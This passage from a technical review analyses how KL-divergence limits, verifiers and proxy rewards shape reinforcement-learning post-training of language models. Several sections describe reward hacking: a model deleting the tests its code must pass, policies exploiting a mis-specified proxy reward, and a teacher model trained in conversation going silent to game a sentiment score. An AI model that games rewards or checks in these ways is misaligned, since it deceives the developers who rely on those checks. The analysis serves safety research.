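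The damage may be real for this setup, but it is not evidence that the two objectives conflict. The supervised examples and the verifier use the same labels, so a model that fitted the examples perfectly would also earn full reward on them. The theorem on supervised loss would then predict no increase in that loss. The observed damage must have other causes, such as imperfect fitting, poor generalisation to new sentences or a change of output format.

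The evidence also comes from only one small model and one two-way classification task, with no long reasoning to preserve. Niu and colleagues do not report repeated runs. With a test set of 1,000 sentences, sampling alone would give each accuracy figure an error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the two-point fall below the original model could be partly due to chance.

Other experiments show that the stages affect each other, but that neither always undoes the other. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning (2026)* traces some weak results for supervised training to two bugs in the OpenRLHF training library, one in the optimiser and one in how the library averaged the loss. Reinforcement learning started with a higher reward and ended with a higher score when the initial model had been fine-tuned correctly.

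Too much supervised training can spoil this benefit. In *When RL Fails after SFT (2026)*, overtrained models gave over-confident predictions for each token and gained much less from later reinforcement learning than moderately trained ones. Their weights also moved less, even though their gradients were larger.

The choice of examples also matters. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning (2026)*, reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy the model already has, while supervised training strengthens only those in the demonstrations. After training on demonstrations from the larger model Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model lost skills on many more tasks than a Qwen model did, probably because the demonstrations were less like the text Gemma produces. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the fine-tuned Qwen model even scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement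 learning. The damage from a supervised stage therefore seems to depend on how long the stage lasts and how much its examples differ from what the model would have written, both of which developers can control.

### Prompts the base model almost never solves

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study how many attempts reinforcement learning needs, which the formulas for the best policy do not give. They use a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the final layer. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is N tokens long, and the vocabulary has k tokens. An outcome reward is a verifier's score for the whole response.

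The impossibility theorems assume that some setting of the weights always scores the correct next token above every alternative by at least a margin γ, provided the earlier tokens are correct. Scaling up those weights brings the success rate on every prompt as close to 100% as desired. The theorems therefore assume that a nearly perfect policy exists, and they address what it takes to reach it.

The training method is the simplest form of policy gradient. The learner samples a response and, if it is correct, adjusts the weights to make it more probable. On prompts where the sampling distribution gives the correct response a probability of at least α, the method reaches an error of ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/(αγ²ε), ignoring logarithmic factors and the share of prompts that qualify. A variant that makes several attempts per prompt needs about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² verifier checks.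 Both numbers are manageable when α is one in a hundred but too large to be practical when it is one in a trillion.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile to extend the analysis from single prompts to average error. For a target error of ε, they rank the prompts by the base model's success rate, and the quantile is the rate at the boundary of the hardest fraction ε. The number of checks needed grows as one over this rate. Suppose a base model solves 90% of prompts at least one time in ten, and the remaining 10% one time in a trillion. If the target error is 15%, the trained model can fail all the hard prompts, and one over the rate is at most ten. If the target is 5%, the model must learn to solve some of the hard prompts, and one over the rate is a trillion.

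They also prove that no other learning method can do much better in the worst case. The core of the proof is a guessing game in which the correct response is equally likely to be any of m candidates and each guess gets only a yes or a no. After l guesses, the chance of still being wrong is at least (m − l)/m, so a learner has to try a sizeable share of the candidates. For a prompt on which the base model is no better than random, m is k^N, which is about 10¹⁹³ for a vocabulary of 32 and responses of 128 tokens.

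Better pre-training does not remove the barrier in this model. Any pre-training method can leave the hardest prompts at chance level when there are too few labelled examples. Once there are enough to avoid that, ordinary supervised training already reaches the target error, up to logarithmic factors, so reinforcement learning can add little.

In a simulation with these sizes, the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² for 4 of 32 groups of prompts. The researchers trained for 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples, about four million samples in all. Success rates on those four groups stayed at zero, while groups with higher starting success rates improved.

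Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, sampling 64 answers to each. The post-trained model did better across most of the difficulty range, but neither model produced a correct answer on the hardest problems. The test cannot distinguish problems a model can never solve from those it rarely solves, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would still fail all 64 about 94% of the time.

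The lower bound is also a worst case in that the prompts in the proof's hard examples share almost no useful features, so learning to solve one does not help with another. Real networks share features across prompts, and practice on easier problems may raise the success rate on harder ones until sampling starts to find correct answers. The theorem allows for this but shows that it is not guaranteed.

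None of these training methods uses a KL penalty. The barrier exists because reward is rare, so lifting a limit on divergence would not remove it.

### How checking each step changes the result

A process reward scores the work as it proceeds. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's version, the learner can check after each token whether the response so far matches the beginning of the correct one. It can therefore find the first token by trial and error, keep it, and do the same for the second.

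With an outcome reward, the difficulties of the tokens multiply, because one wrong token spoils the whole attempt, whereas with a process reward they add up. In the worst case, a process reward cuts the factor k^N in the number of checks to about N × k, which for the simulated task is a drop from 10¹⁹³ to 4,096. The base model then needs a reasonable chance only of producing each correct token after a correct beginning, not the full response, and even random guessing gives a chance of 1/k per token. In the simulation, process rewards raised the average success rate on the four groups of prompts where outcome rewards had achieved nothing.

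This result requires a checker that never misjudges a partial answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn one. Real problems have many valid routes to a solution, and a checker that recognised only one of them would reject good reasoning. A learned checker would also be vulnerable to reward hacking.

### Existence and search

Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, distinguishes whether a good policy exists from how hard it is to find under the KL-penalised objective. In his construction, one hidden sequence of tokens leads to the reward. The base model slightly favours the correct next token as long as every earlier token is correct. After one wrong token, its predictions become uniform.

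Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the base model gives the correct one a probability of 60% at each step, and the sequence is 101 tokens long. If a learner can only sample complete outputs from the beginning, each sample has about a 7 × 10⁻²³ chance of getting the first 100 tokens right. By Rege's bound, the learner needs at least 5 × 10²¹ samples to identify the last token reliably. Seeing the model's full next-token probabilities along each sampled output does not help, because they give no information about beginnings that the model did not produce.

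A learner that can return to a partial answer does far better. It samples the first token many times, keeps the more frequent result, and repeats from there. About 38,000 next-token samples recover the whole sequence with 95% confidence. A single check of the reward then settles a last token, for which the base model gives each option equal probability, and the learner can specify the tilted distribution exactly. Rege proves that the gap between the two learners grows exponentially with sequence length, even though the reward, the KL penalty and the set of allowed policies are identical.

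Returning to partial answers works here because the base model already slightly prefers the correct token at every step. On a problem where it had no such preference, this would not be enough, and the learner would need a process reward.

Full success requires a divergence of ln(1/p), and finding a first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected number of attempts grows exponentially with the required divergence. If the base model solves one prompt once in 10,000 attempts and another once in ten trillion, the required divergence is 9.2 nats for the first and 30 for the second, but the expected number of attempts is a billion times larger for the second.

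This sets a rough ceiling on how large a budget is useful in outcome-based training. If developers can sample a million attempts at a prompt, training will usually find a correct answer only if p is at least about one in a million, and full success then requires no more than about 14 nats. A budget above that would seldom rule out a success that sampling from the base model could have found. The ceiling can be too low when practice on other prompts raises p during training, because divergence is still measured from the original base model. It also assumes that training diverges from the base model only to make answers correct.

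## Theory: what a divergence limit guarantees about harmful behaviour

A KL limit of 14 nats lets a model go from solving a problem once in a million attempts, as the base model does, to solving it every time. The same limit permits an equally large rise in any harmful behaviour that starts out equally rare, because KL divergence depends only on probabilities, not on whether the behaviour is correct or harmful.

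### How far a rare act can rise

Suppose that on some prompt the base model commits a harmful act, such as deleting the tests its code is supposed to pass, once in a million outputs. The coin-flip bound applies again, with the policy's success rate replaced by h, its probability of the harmful act, and the base model's success rate replaced by one in a million.

With a budget of 1 nat, h can reach about 9.5%. The policy then commits the act 95,000 times as often as the base model, but this factor enters the divergence only as its logarithm, 11.5. With 10 nats, h can reach about 76%. Even a hundredth of a nat lets h reach 0.16%, roughly 1,600 times the starting rate.

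To guarantee that the act stays below ten in a million, the KL budget would have to be about 0.000014 nats. On a prompt that the base model solves 1% of the time, that budget would let the success rate rise only to about 1.05%. A budget small enough to guarantee that a rare act stays rare would therefore also prevent nearly all learning.

The same weakness affects forecasts of the worst output in a large deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a score that is higher for worse outcomes, and compares the distribution fitted in advance with the one met in deployment. Under any positive limit on the divergence between them, however small, their one-in-N scores (the level exceeded on average once in N outputs) can differ by any chosen amount if N is large enough. The paper constructs such a pair by taking an exponential distribution and mixing in a shifted copy of it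 with a weight of 2/N. With N at one million, the one-in-a-million score can rise from 13.8 to at least 23.8 at a divergence below 0.00004 nats.

### Two stricter limits

Other measures of divergence give more weight to large increases in probability. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(y) × [ π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 ]²

This is the variance, over the base model's outputs, of the ratio between the two probabilities. Because it squares the ratio instead of taking its logarithm, a 95,000-fold increase counts for far more than it does in the KL divergence.

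A ratio limit requires π(y) ≤ M × π₀(y) for every output y, so no output becomes more than M times as probable as it was under π₀.

We can compare the three limits fairly by setting each to the smallest value that lets a model always solve a problem the base model solves 1% of the time. The filtered model makes each correct output 100 times as probable and removes the wrong ones. Its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, its chi-squared divergence is 0.01 × 99² + 0.99 × 1 = 99, and its largest probability ratio is 100. No policy that is always correct has a lower value on any of the three measures.

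The bounds on a harmful act of base probability a follow from the definitions. Grouping outputs never increases the chi-squared divergence either, so a limit of 99 requires

(h − a)² / [ a(1 − a) ] ≤ 99

which allows h to reach a + √(99a(1 − a)). For the ratio limit, adding up the inequality over all the harmful outputs gives h ≤ 100a. The table shows the highest probability that each limit allows. Its figures are worked out here from these formulas and do not come from a published study.

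| Base probability of the act | KL limit of 4.6 nats | Chi-squared limit of 99 | Ratio limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 75% | 32% | 10% |
| One in a million | 38% | 1% | 0.01% |
| One in a billion | 25% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |

All three limits allow the same amount of learning on this problem, but they differ by a factor of thousands in how much they restrain an act that starts at a probability of one in a million. The gap widens as the act becomes rarer. Russo proves that, for a fixed limit, the highest permitted probability of an act with base-model probability a shrinks in proportion to √a under chi-squared, but only to 1/ln(1/a) under KL (which he calls the forward KL). If the act's base-model probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the highest probability KL permits falls only from 38% to 25%.

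The limits are also nested. A ratio limit of 100 implies a chi-squared divergence of at most 99, which in turn implies a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats, but neither implication holds in reverse.

The ratio limit also controls the severity of harm as well as its frequency. If every output is at most 100 times as probable as before, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it was, on any non-negative scale of harm. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this idea to design quantilizers, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the base model's outputs by reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as probable. If the reward comes from a verifier and q equals the base model's success rate, the quantilizer is the same as the filtered model.

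None of these limits helps much on hard problems. If the base model succeeds 0.01% of the time, the smallest limits that permit full success are a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 9,999 and a probability ratio of 10,000. Under these limits, a harmful act with a base probability of one in a million can reach 71%, 10% and 1% respectively. If the base model succeeds only once in a million attempts, the limits needed for full success all let the harmful act reach 100%, because any limit that lets one set of outputs become certain also lets any other set with the same base probability become certain.

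### The worst policy and the policy that reward selects

These percentages describe the worst policy within each limit, and training for reward does not necessarily produce it. One such policy commits the act 38% of the time with a divergence of 4.6 nats. If the verifier rejects the act, this policy's success rate is about 0.6%, lower than the base model's 1%, so training that rewards correct answers would move away from it.

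With the same budget, the filtered model has the highest reward of any policy. Its probability of committing the act is the base probability of outputs that are both harmful and correct, divided by 1%. That is at most 0.01%, and it is zero if the verifier rejects every harmful output. The tilted distributions also never raise an output's probability by a factor of more than 1/p, where p is the base success rate. So with a right-or-wrong reward, the exact optimum under a KL penalty meets the ratio limit even if that limit isn't imposed.

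Russo reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the filtering method. He proves that the filtered model earns the most reward of any policy within a certain chi-squared limit, which the data determine. If the whole output counts as a single action, the limit equals the relative gain in success, which is 99 when the success rate rises from 1% to 100%. He calls filtering conservative because when it fails, it does so by hardly changing the policy. In his example, an agent chooses at random between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating its successful attempts raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%, although always choosing the better action would give 50.5%. This caution reduces reward where success depends partly on luck, as it can for an agent in an unpredictable environment.

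The protection also weakens if the budget is larger than necessary. Suppose the harmful outputs all pass the verifier, so that the filtered model commits the act 0.01% of the time. A budget of 10 nats is 5.4 nats more than the filtered model needs on this problem. Within that budget, a policy could commit the act in about 66% of its outputs, and the verifier would still mark every output correct. A small KL penalty would favour the filtered model over this policy, but only if training came close to the exact optimum.

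Even the filtered model is dangerous when cheating is the base model's likeliest way to pass. Suppose the base model solves a coding problem honestly once in 100 million attempts and deletes the tests once in a million. If the verifier accepts both, about 99% of the filtered model's outputs delete the tests. The bound a/p still holds, but it is close to one here because most of the base model's passing attempts delete the tests.

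### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

An error in the reward can have a much larger effect when the reward has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Their theorem applies to heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of exceeding a score x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any KL budget above zero and any target, some policy within the budget has an average reward above the target.

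The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of outputs that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The relative probabilities among those outputs stay the same, as do those among the rest. Because the outputs above the threshold each score more than t, they add at least about c to the average reward in total. The divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/F), where F is the base probability of scoring above t. For a heavy tail, ln(1/F) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises, while the gain in reward stays at least about c.

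For example, let F, the base probability of scoring above t, be 1/t³, which gives an average reward of 1.5. With t at one million and c at 100, the policy raises the probability of scoring above t from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.01%. Its average reward increases by about 150, and its divergence is 0.003 nats. Raising t to one billion leaves the gain unchanged but lowers the divergence to 0.000005 nats. If the tail were exponential instead, ln(1/F) would equal t, and a gain of about c would require a divergence of about c nats however large t became.

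Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where the reward depends only on the finished text and any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some policy. They also show that if the true value V is light-tailed, a divergence close to zero keeps its average close to the base model's. The proxy reward can then grow without bound while the outputs get no better. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online account of the same work, adds that if V is heavy-tailed, its average has no guaranteed lower bound. So if the harm from the base model's rare disasters is heavy-tailed, even a tiny KL limit does not bound the expected harm.

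Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time, so observers could easily miss the difference. One reader of the online account objected that training must sample the extreme outputs before reinforcing them, and that their enormous rewards would stand out. The researchers accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but they still worried about future training methods whose rewards developers could not inspect.

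The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the limit, but Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training must find them. Under a fixed penalty weight, the objective has no maximum, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which might improve the true value too. They are more pessimistic about a hard KL limit. They argue informally that a policy at the limit can get more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can stay within the limit by making the exploits rarer or its ordinary answers worse. Once the reward is already large, the policy loses less by worsening its ordinary answers.

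### Light tails and bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average V under the tilted distribution grows without bound as the penalty weakens. This happens because exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so when X is independent of V, the tilt acts on V exactly as it would if there were no error.

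Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues expect real reward models to violate it. In their counterexample, V follows a standard bell curve, and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where the error follows a wider bell curve centred on zero. The proxy is therefore right on average at every value of V. However, nearly all outputs with very high proxy scores have V in that range, so selecting for still higher scores soon stops raising the average V. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0. It is actually 1, the top of the range, but the conclusion is the same.

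To see which case applies in practice, the researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores of the Llama texts roughly followed a bell curve, as did the small model's scores on random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

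Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats. Doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is some evidence against heavy tails in these two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both models are small by current standards. Heavy tails are more likely when an agent is rewarded for profits, or for scores in a simulator with exploitable bugs.

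A verifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot be heavy-tailed and the theorem does not apply. The average score can rise by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.04 at a divergence of 0.003 nats. At the same divergence, the heavy-tailed reward in the example above rose by 150. Developers can also clip an unbounded reward to a fixed range, but this may create a new error. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a moderately large loss to a huge one.

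Even when rewards are bounded, training can favour the wrong outputs. Russo gives an example with 100 options whose rewards all lie between 0 and 1. One option reliably gives about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or 1. An agent first chooses at random, then imitates the choices whose reward exceeded a threshold. A moderately high threshold leads it to favour the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, the agent imitates the erratic options, which sometimes give almost 1, and its average reward falls.

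### How the cost of a wrong proxy grows

Between a perfect verifier and a heavy-tailed error lies the ordinary case of a reward that is somewhat wrong. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for what such a reward costs. They compare the best policy under a penalty for the true reward r* with the best policy under the same penalty for the proxy reward r* + X, and score both by the true reward. The loss from using the proxy is

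loss = Cov( r*, w × [ 1 − exp(X/β) / E*[exp(X/β)] ] )

The covariance is over the base model's outputs. The factor w is how much the tilt for the true reward changes each output's probability, and E* is the average over the policy trained on the true reward. Relative to that policy, training on the proxy multiplies each output's probability by exp(X/β) and then rescales. The rescaling cancels any error that is the same for all outputs, but the effect of an error that favours some outputs over others grows exponentially as β falls.

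Suppose the base model almost always gives an honest answer with a true reward of 0.9, but once in a million outputs it finds an exploit with a true reward of 0. The proxy scores the honest answer correctly but gives the exploit 1. Optimizing the proxy multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(0.1/β). The best policy uses the exploit 0.015% of the time at β = 0.02, 2.2% at β = 0.01, and 99.8% at β = 0.005. The loss in true reward rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 to 0.9, then levels off because little reward is left to lose.

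The sharp transition makes it risky to judge a penalty by trying slightly stronger ones. A developer who found nearly perfect behaviour at β = 0.02 would have little warning that a penalty four times weaker, β = 0.005, reverses the result. In this example, the divergence rises from about 0.2 nats at β = 0.01 to 13.8 nats at β = 0.005. A budget of 1 nat would limit the exploit to a rate of 9.5%, the same limit it would place on any other act that starts at one in a million.

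Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss for bounded rewards. The bound is the product of the typical size of the proxy's error on the base model's outputs, the spread of the true reward on those outputs, and a constant. In the worst case, the constant is exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute value of either reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is about 7 at β = 1 and about 5 billion at β = 0.1. The bound is informative under a strong penalty, but under the weak penalties common in reasoning training, it would be informative only if the proxy were implausibly accurate.

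Averaging several reward models can reduce the error. The same paper proves that, as the number n of independently trained reward models grows, the result of training on their average approaches the result of training on their expected score, with an error proportional to 1/√n. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from one reward model to the next but not mistakes they share, and reward models fine-tuned from the same starting model are likely to share some. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also trace part of the problem to training reward models on comparisons between pairs of outputs, which show which output people prefer but not by how much. A reward model can therefore rank outputs correctly and still be far off in its scores.

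### Staying close to an imitation of trusted behaviour

All of these guarantees limit harm only relative to what the base model does. Developers may care more about staying close to the people whose writing the base model learned to imitate. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping a model close to the base model does not guarantee that it stays close to those people.

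KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance via a third. Suppose a trusted person never commits a certain act, and a model trained to imitate that person commits it once in a million outputs. The divergence of the person from the model is about a millionth of a nat, which is excellent by the standard used in such training. Yet a policy within 1 nat of the model can commit the act in 9.5% of its outputs, and its divergence from the person is then infinite because the person never commits the act.

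Cohen and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator would have this flaw in unfamiliar situations. Their imitator assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about how the trusted person behaves. The starting weight halves for each extra bit in the program that expresses the hypothesis, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. The imitator then updates these weights using the person's recorded actions.

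For each hypothesis there is a variant in which the person behaves the same way until some event happens for the first time, and maximises the reward from then on. The hypothesis and its variant make identical predictions until the event happens, so data from before the event cannot change their relative weights. If the variant takes Δ extra bits to express, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) after the event, and a policy can switch to that behaviour while adding at most Δ × ln 2 nats to its divergence from the imitator. With 100 extra bits, the switch adds at most about 69 nats, however long the policy then maximises the reward.

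The number of extra bits depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe. More training data helps only because more of the simple events will already have happened, so the simplest event still to come is more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A policy could also imitate people faithfully until such an event occurred, then use its whole divergence budget at that moment.

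The ideal imitator cannot be computed, and real language models may not spread probability the same way. The argument also matters for safety only if earning nearly the highest possible reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible for a capable agent that could interfere with its own reward. The argument applies less directly to a single short answer to a mathematics problem.

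The researchers looked for the same effect in a real model by training Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, to play a teacher in a written conversation. The unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, so the teacher could collect more rewards by prompting more replies.

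A constant KL penalty per token was hard to tune because the reward overwhelmed it at some strengths and the teacher never learned at others. Cohen and colleagues instead built a hard limit into the policy network, which capped the total KL over the conversation at 10 or 20 nats and let the teacher distribute it in whatever way earned the most reward.

With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, the sentiment classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, and the short turns left room for many more replies. The first few silences accounted for most of the teacher's divergence from the base model. After them, the base model also gave further silence a high probability, so continuing added little divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher switched to silence less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations,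 it preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they infer that the policy was further from human behaviour than from the base model. They did not measure how often real teachers do this, and their evidence comes from only six policies, since they discarded a seventh that had learned too little. Still, as the theory predicts, the policies used their limited divergence to switch once to a simple pattern, which the base model then continued.

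The researchers also lengthened the conversations to 512 tokens without raising the total budget. This halved the permitted divergence per token but did not reduce the share of empty turns, which stayed about the same under the 10-nat budget and rose under the 20-nat budget. The switch adds to the divergence only once, and a longer output leaves more text after it. A model can therefore change its behaviour completely early in a long chain of thought while its average divergence per token stays small.

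Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, is a worse measure to limit than KL divergence. A limit on total variation distance lets a policy move probability to the highest-reward actions, however rare they were in the base model. To permit full success on a problem the base model solves 1% of the time, the limit would have to be 0.99, which would let the probability of any harmful act rise to at least 99%. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the base model.

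They propose replacing the reference model with a pessimistic imitator of the trusted person, which makes more actions impossible. The imitator assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis about the person that remains plausible. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, the imitator never assigns an action more probability than the person would. A policy's divergence from the person is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, so a limit on divergence from the imitator also holds for the person.

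This imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one, and the agent asks a human for help with the remaining probability. In theory, the agent asks less often as it learns. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for language models, and Cohen and colleagues expect that it would also limit an agent whose best ideas would never occur to a person. Even a perfect version would rule out only the acts that the trusted person never commits. If the person commits an act one time in a million, its probability could still rise to 9.5% under a divergence limit of 1 nat.

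## Experiments: how close training comes to the best trade-off

The theory gives the best policy at each divergence and the worst policy within each limit, and a trained model lies between them. The reward-divergence frontier depends only on the base model and the reward, so researchers can estimate it first and then measure how far below it each training method falls.

### The gap between training methods and the frontier

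Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for two tasks. In the safety task, the open model Zephyr-7B had to respond safely to BeaverTails, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In the summarisation task, the smaller Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts. Reward models trained on preference data scored both models' outputs.

They estimated the frontier from 10,000 scored base-model outputs per prompt, reweighting them by exp(r/β) for values of β from 0.01 to 10.

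Reweighting n samples cannot produce a divergence above ln n, which it reaches when one sample gets all the weight. For 10,000 samples this limit is 9.21 nats, and the estimated safety frontier stops at 9.14. Near that end, the estimate is close to the score of the best of the 10,000 samples, and the true frontier could be higher because rarer outputs missing from the sample might score better. At high divergences, the measured gaps are therefore more likely to be too small than too large.

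The researchers compared three training methods with this frontier. GRPO, which DeepSeek used, compares each output with others for the same prompt. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the reward. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They also tested best-of-N sampling, which draws N outputs from the base model without further training and keeps the one with the highest reward. The table gives the largest gain in average reward that each method achieved within the range of the estimated frontier.

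| Method | Safety: gain | Share of limit | Summarisation: gain | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.187 | 48% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

The PPO figure for summarisation leaves out two runs, with gains of 0.214 and 0.212, that the researchers considered too noisy. All three training methods fell well below the frontier at every divergence tested, not just at their peaks.

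Poor tuning probably doesn't explain GRPO's shortfall on safety, because all 13 settings the researchers tried gave peak gains between 1.89 and 2.12. PPO was much more sensitive to its settings, with peaks from 0.92 to 2.08, so a wider search might have found a better PPO run.

The comparison favors some methods over others. DPO never uses the reward model that scores it, so part of its gap may reflect differences between that model and the preference data. Best-of-N uses the reward model to choose an answer to every prompt, whereas a trained network must generalize from its training prompts. Both tasks use graded rewards and small models, so the share of about three quarters may not hold for a large reasoning model trained with a verifier.

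### Best-of-N and its divergence

A short calculation gives the divergence of best-of-N when no two outputs tie and every single output is improbable. Let u be an output's percentile when the base model's outputs are ranked by reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For one random sample, u is uniform. For the best of N samples, u has density N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 samples must all rank lower. Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of an output at percentile u by N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning outputs. Since the average of ln u over the winners is −1/N,

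KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 8.2 nats for N = 10,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the base model has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, and is equally likely to give either. Best-of-N fails only if all N samples are bad, so its divergence approaches ln 2 (0.69 nats) but never exceeds it, while the formula grows without limit. The formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For long texts δ is tiny, so the error is negligible unless N is very large.

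Beirami and colleagues also proposed an estimate of the divergence based on the winning output's probability under the base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this estimate to compare best-of-N with the frontier. Tens of thousands of numerical tests suggest that it doesn't understate the divergence on average, but Beirami and colleagues have not proved this.

With a verifier, many outputs tie. If best-of-N chooses at random among tied outputs, it keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs and among the wrong ones. Its output distribution is therefore a tilted version of the base model's and lies exactly on the frontier. On a prompt that the base model solves 1% of the time, best-of-100 succeeds 63% of the time at a divergence of 2.3 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.6. With graded rewards, best-of-N usually falls slightly short of the frontier, because it uses only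 the ranking of the outputs, while the tilt also depends on how far apart their scores are.

However, best-of-N takes a lot of compute. To approach the high-divergence end of the frontier, it had to generate almost 10,000 outputs for each answer and score each one with the reward model. The results show that sampling can approach the frontier, but they don't show that a network can learn to do so with a single output per answer.

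### Divergence that earns no reward

Every policy below the frontier has more divergence than its reward requires. Let π_β be the tilted distribution with the same expected reward as a policy π. An identity in Dymetman's paper gives

KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π_β ‖ π₀) + KL(π ‖ π_β)

The first term on the right is the minimum needed for that reward, and the second is the excess. The excess grows, for instance, when the model settles on one phrasing of a correct solution.

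Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that training falls short of the best trade-off because it uses too few samples per prompt or because the rewards are badly calibrated, but they tested neither explanation. Their runs provide a little evidence against the first. Raising the number of GRPO samples per prompt from 16 to 64 increased the peak gain on safety only from 2.066 to 2.083, and raising it from 8 to 16 on summarisation lowered the peak gain from 0.276 to 0.273. These comparisons are inconclusive, however, because two other safety runs with identical listed settings differed by 0.2.

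Gradient ascent can also increase divergence more than the gain in reward requires, even without sampling error. The simplest example is a policy that stores one adjustable score per output in a table and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Gradient ascent on the success rate q raises the score of a correct output y at a rate of π(y) × (1 − q), where π(y) is the probability of y. The more likely correct outputs therefore gain probability relative to the other correct outputs, although all of them earn the same reward.

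In Dymetman's toy model with five outputs, the most likely correct output starts with 44% of the probability of all correct outputs. Solving these equations shows that its share rises to 57% when the success rate reaches 90%, and to 79% when it reaches 99%. With unlimited training, the share approaches 100%. The wasted divergence is 0.04 nats at 90% success and 0.27 nats at 99%, and it approaches 0.82 nats with unlimited training. A KL penalty counteracts this drift, but a weak one does so slowly.

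### Networks that cannot represent the filtered model

Dymetman identifies the network itself as a further cause. To match the filtered model, a network must adjust its next-token probabilities at every branching point so that all correct outputs keep their proportions. For some simple verifiers, no standard language model can match the filtered model. Writing one memorised correct answer is far easier, because the network only has to make a single token likely at each step.

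When training cannot reach the filtered model, the penalised objective with a small β ranks the available policy with the highest success rate first, however lopsided that policy is. For example, one policy for the five-output toy model succeeds 93% of the time, stays near the filtered model's proportions and diverges from the base model by 0.44 nats. Another succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output and diverges by 1.22 nats. The second policy has 0.05 more reward and 0.78 nats more divergence, so the objective ranks it higher when β is below about 0.064.

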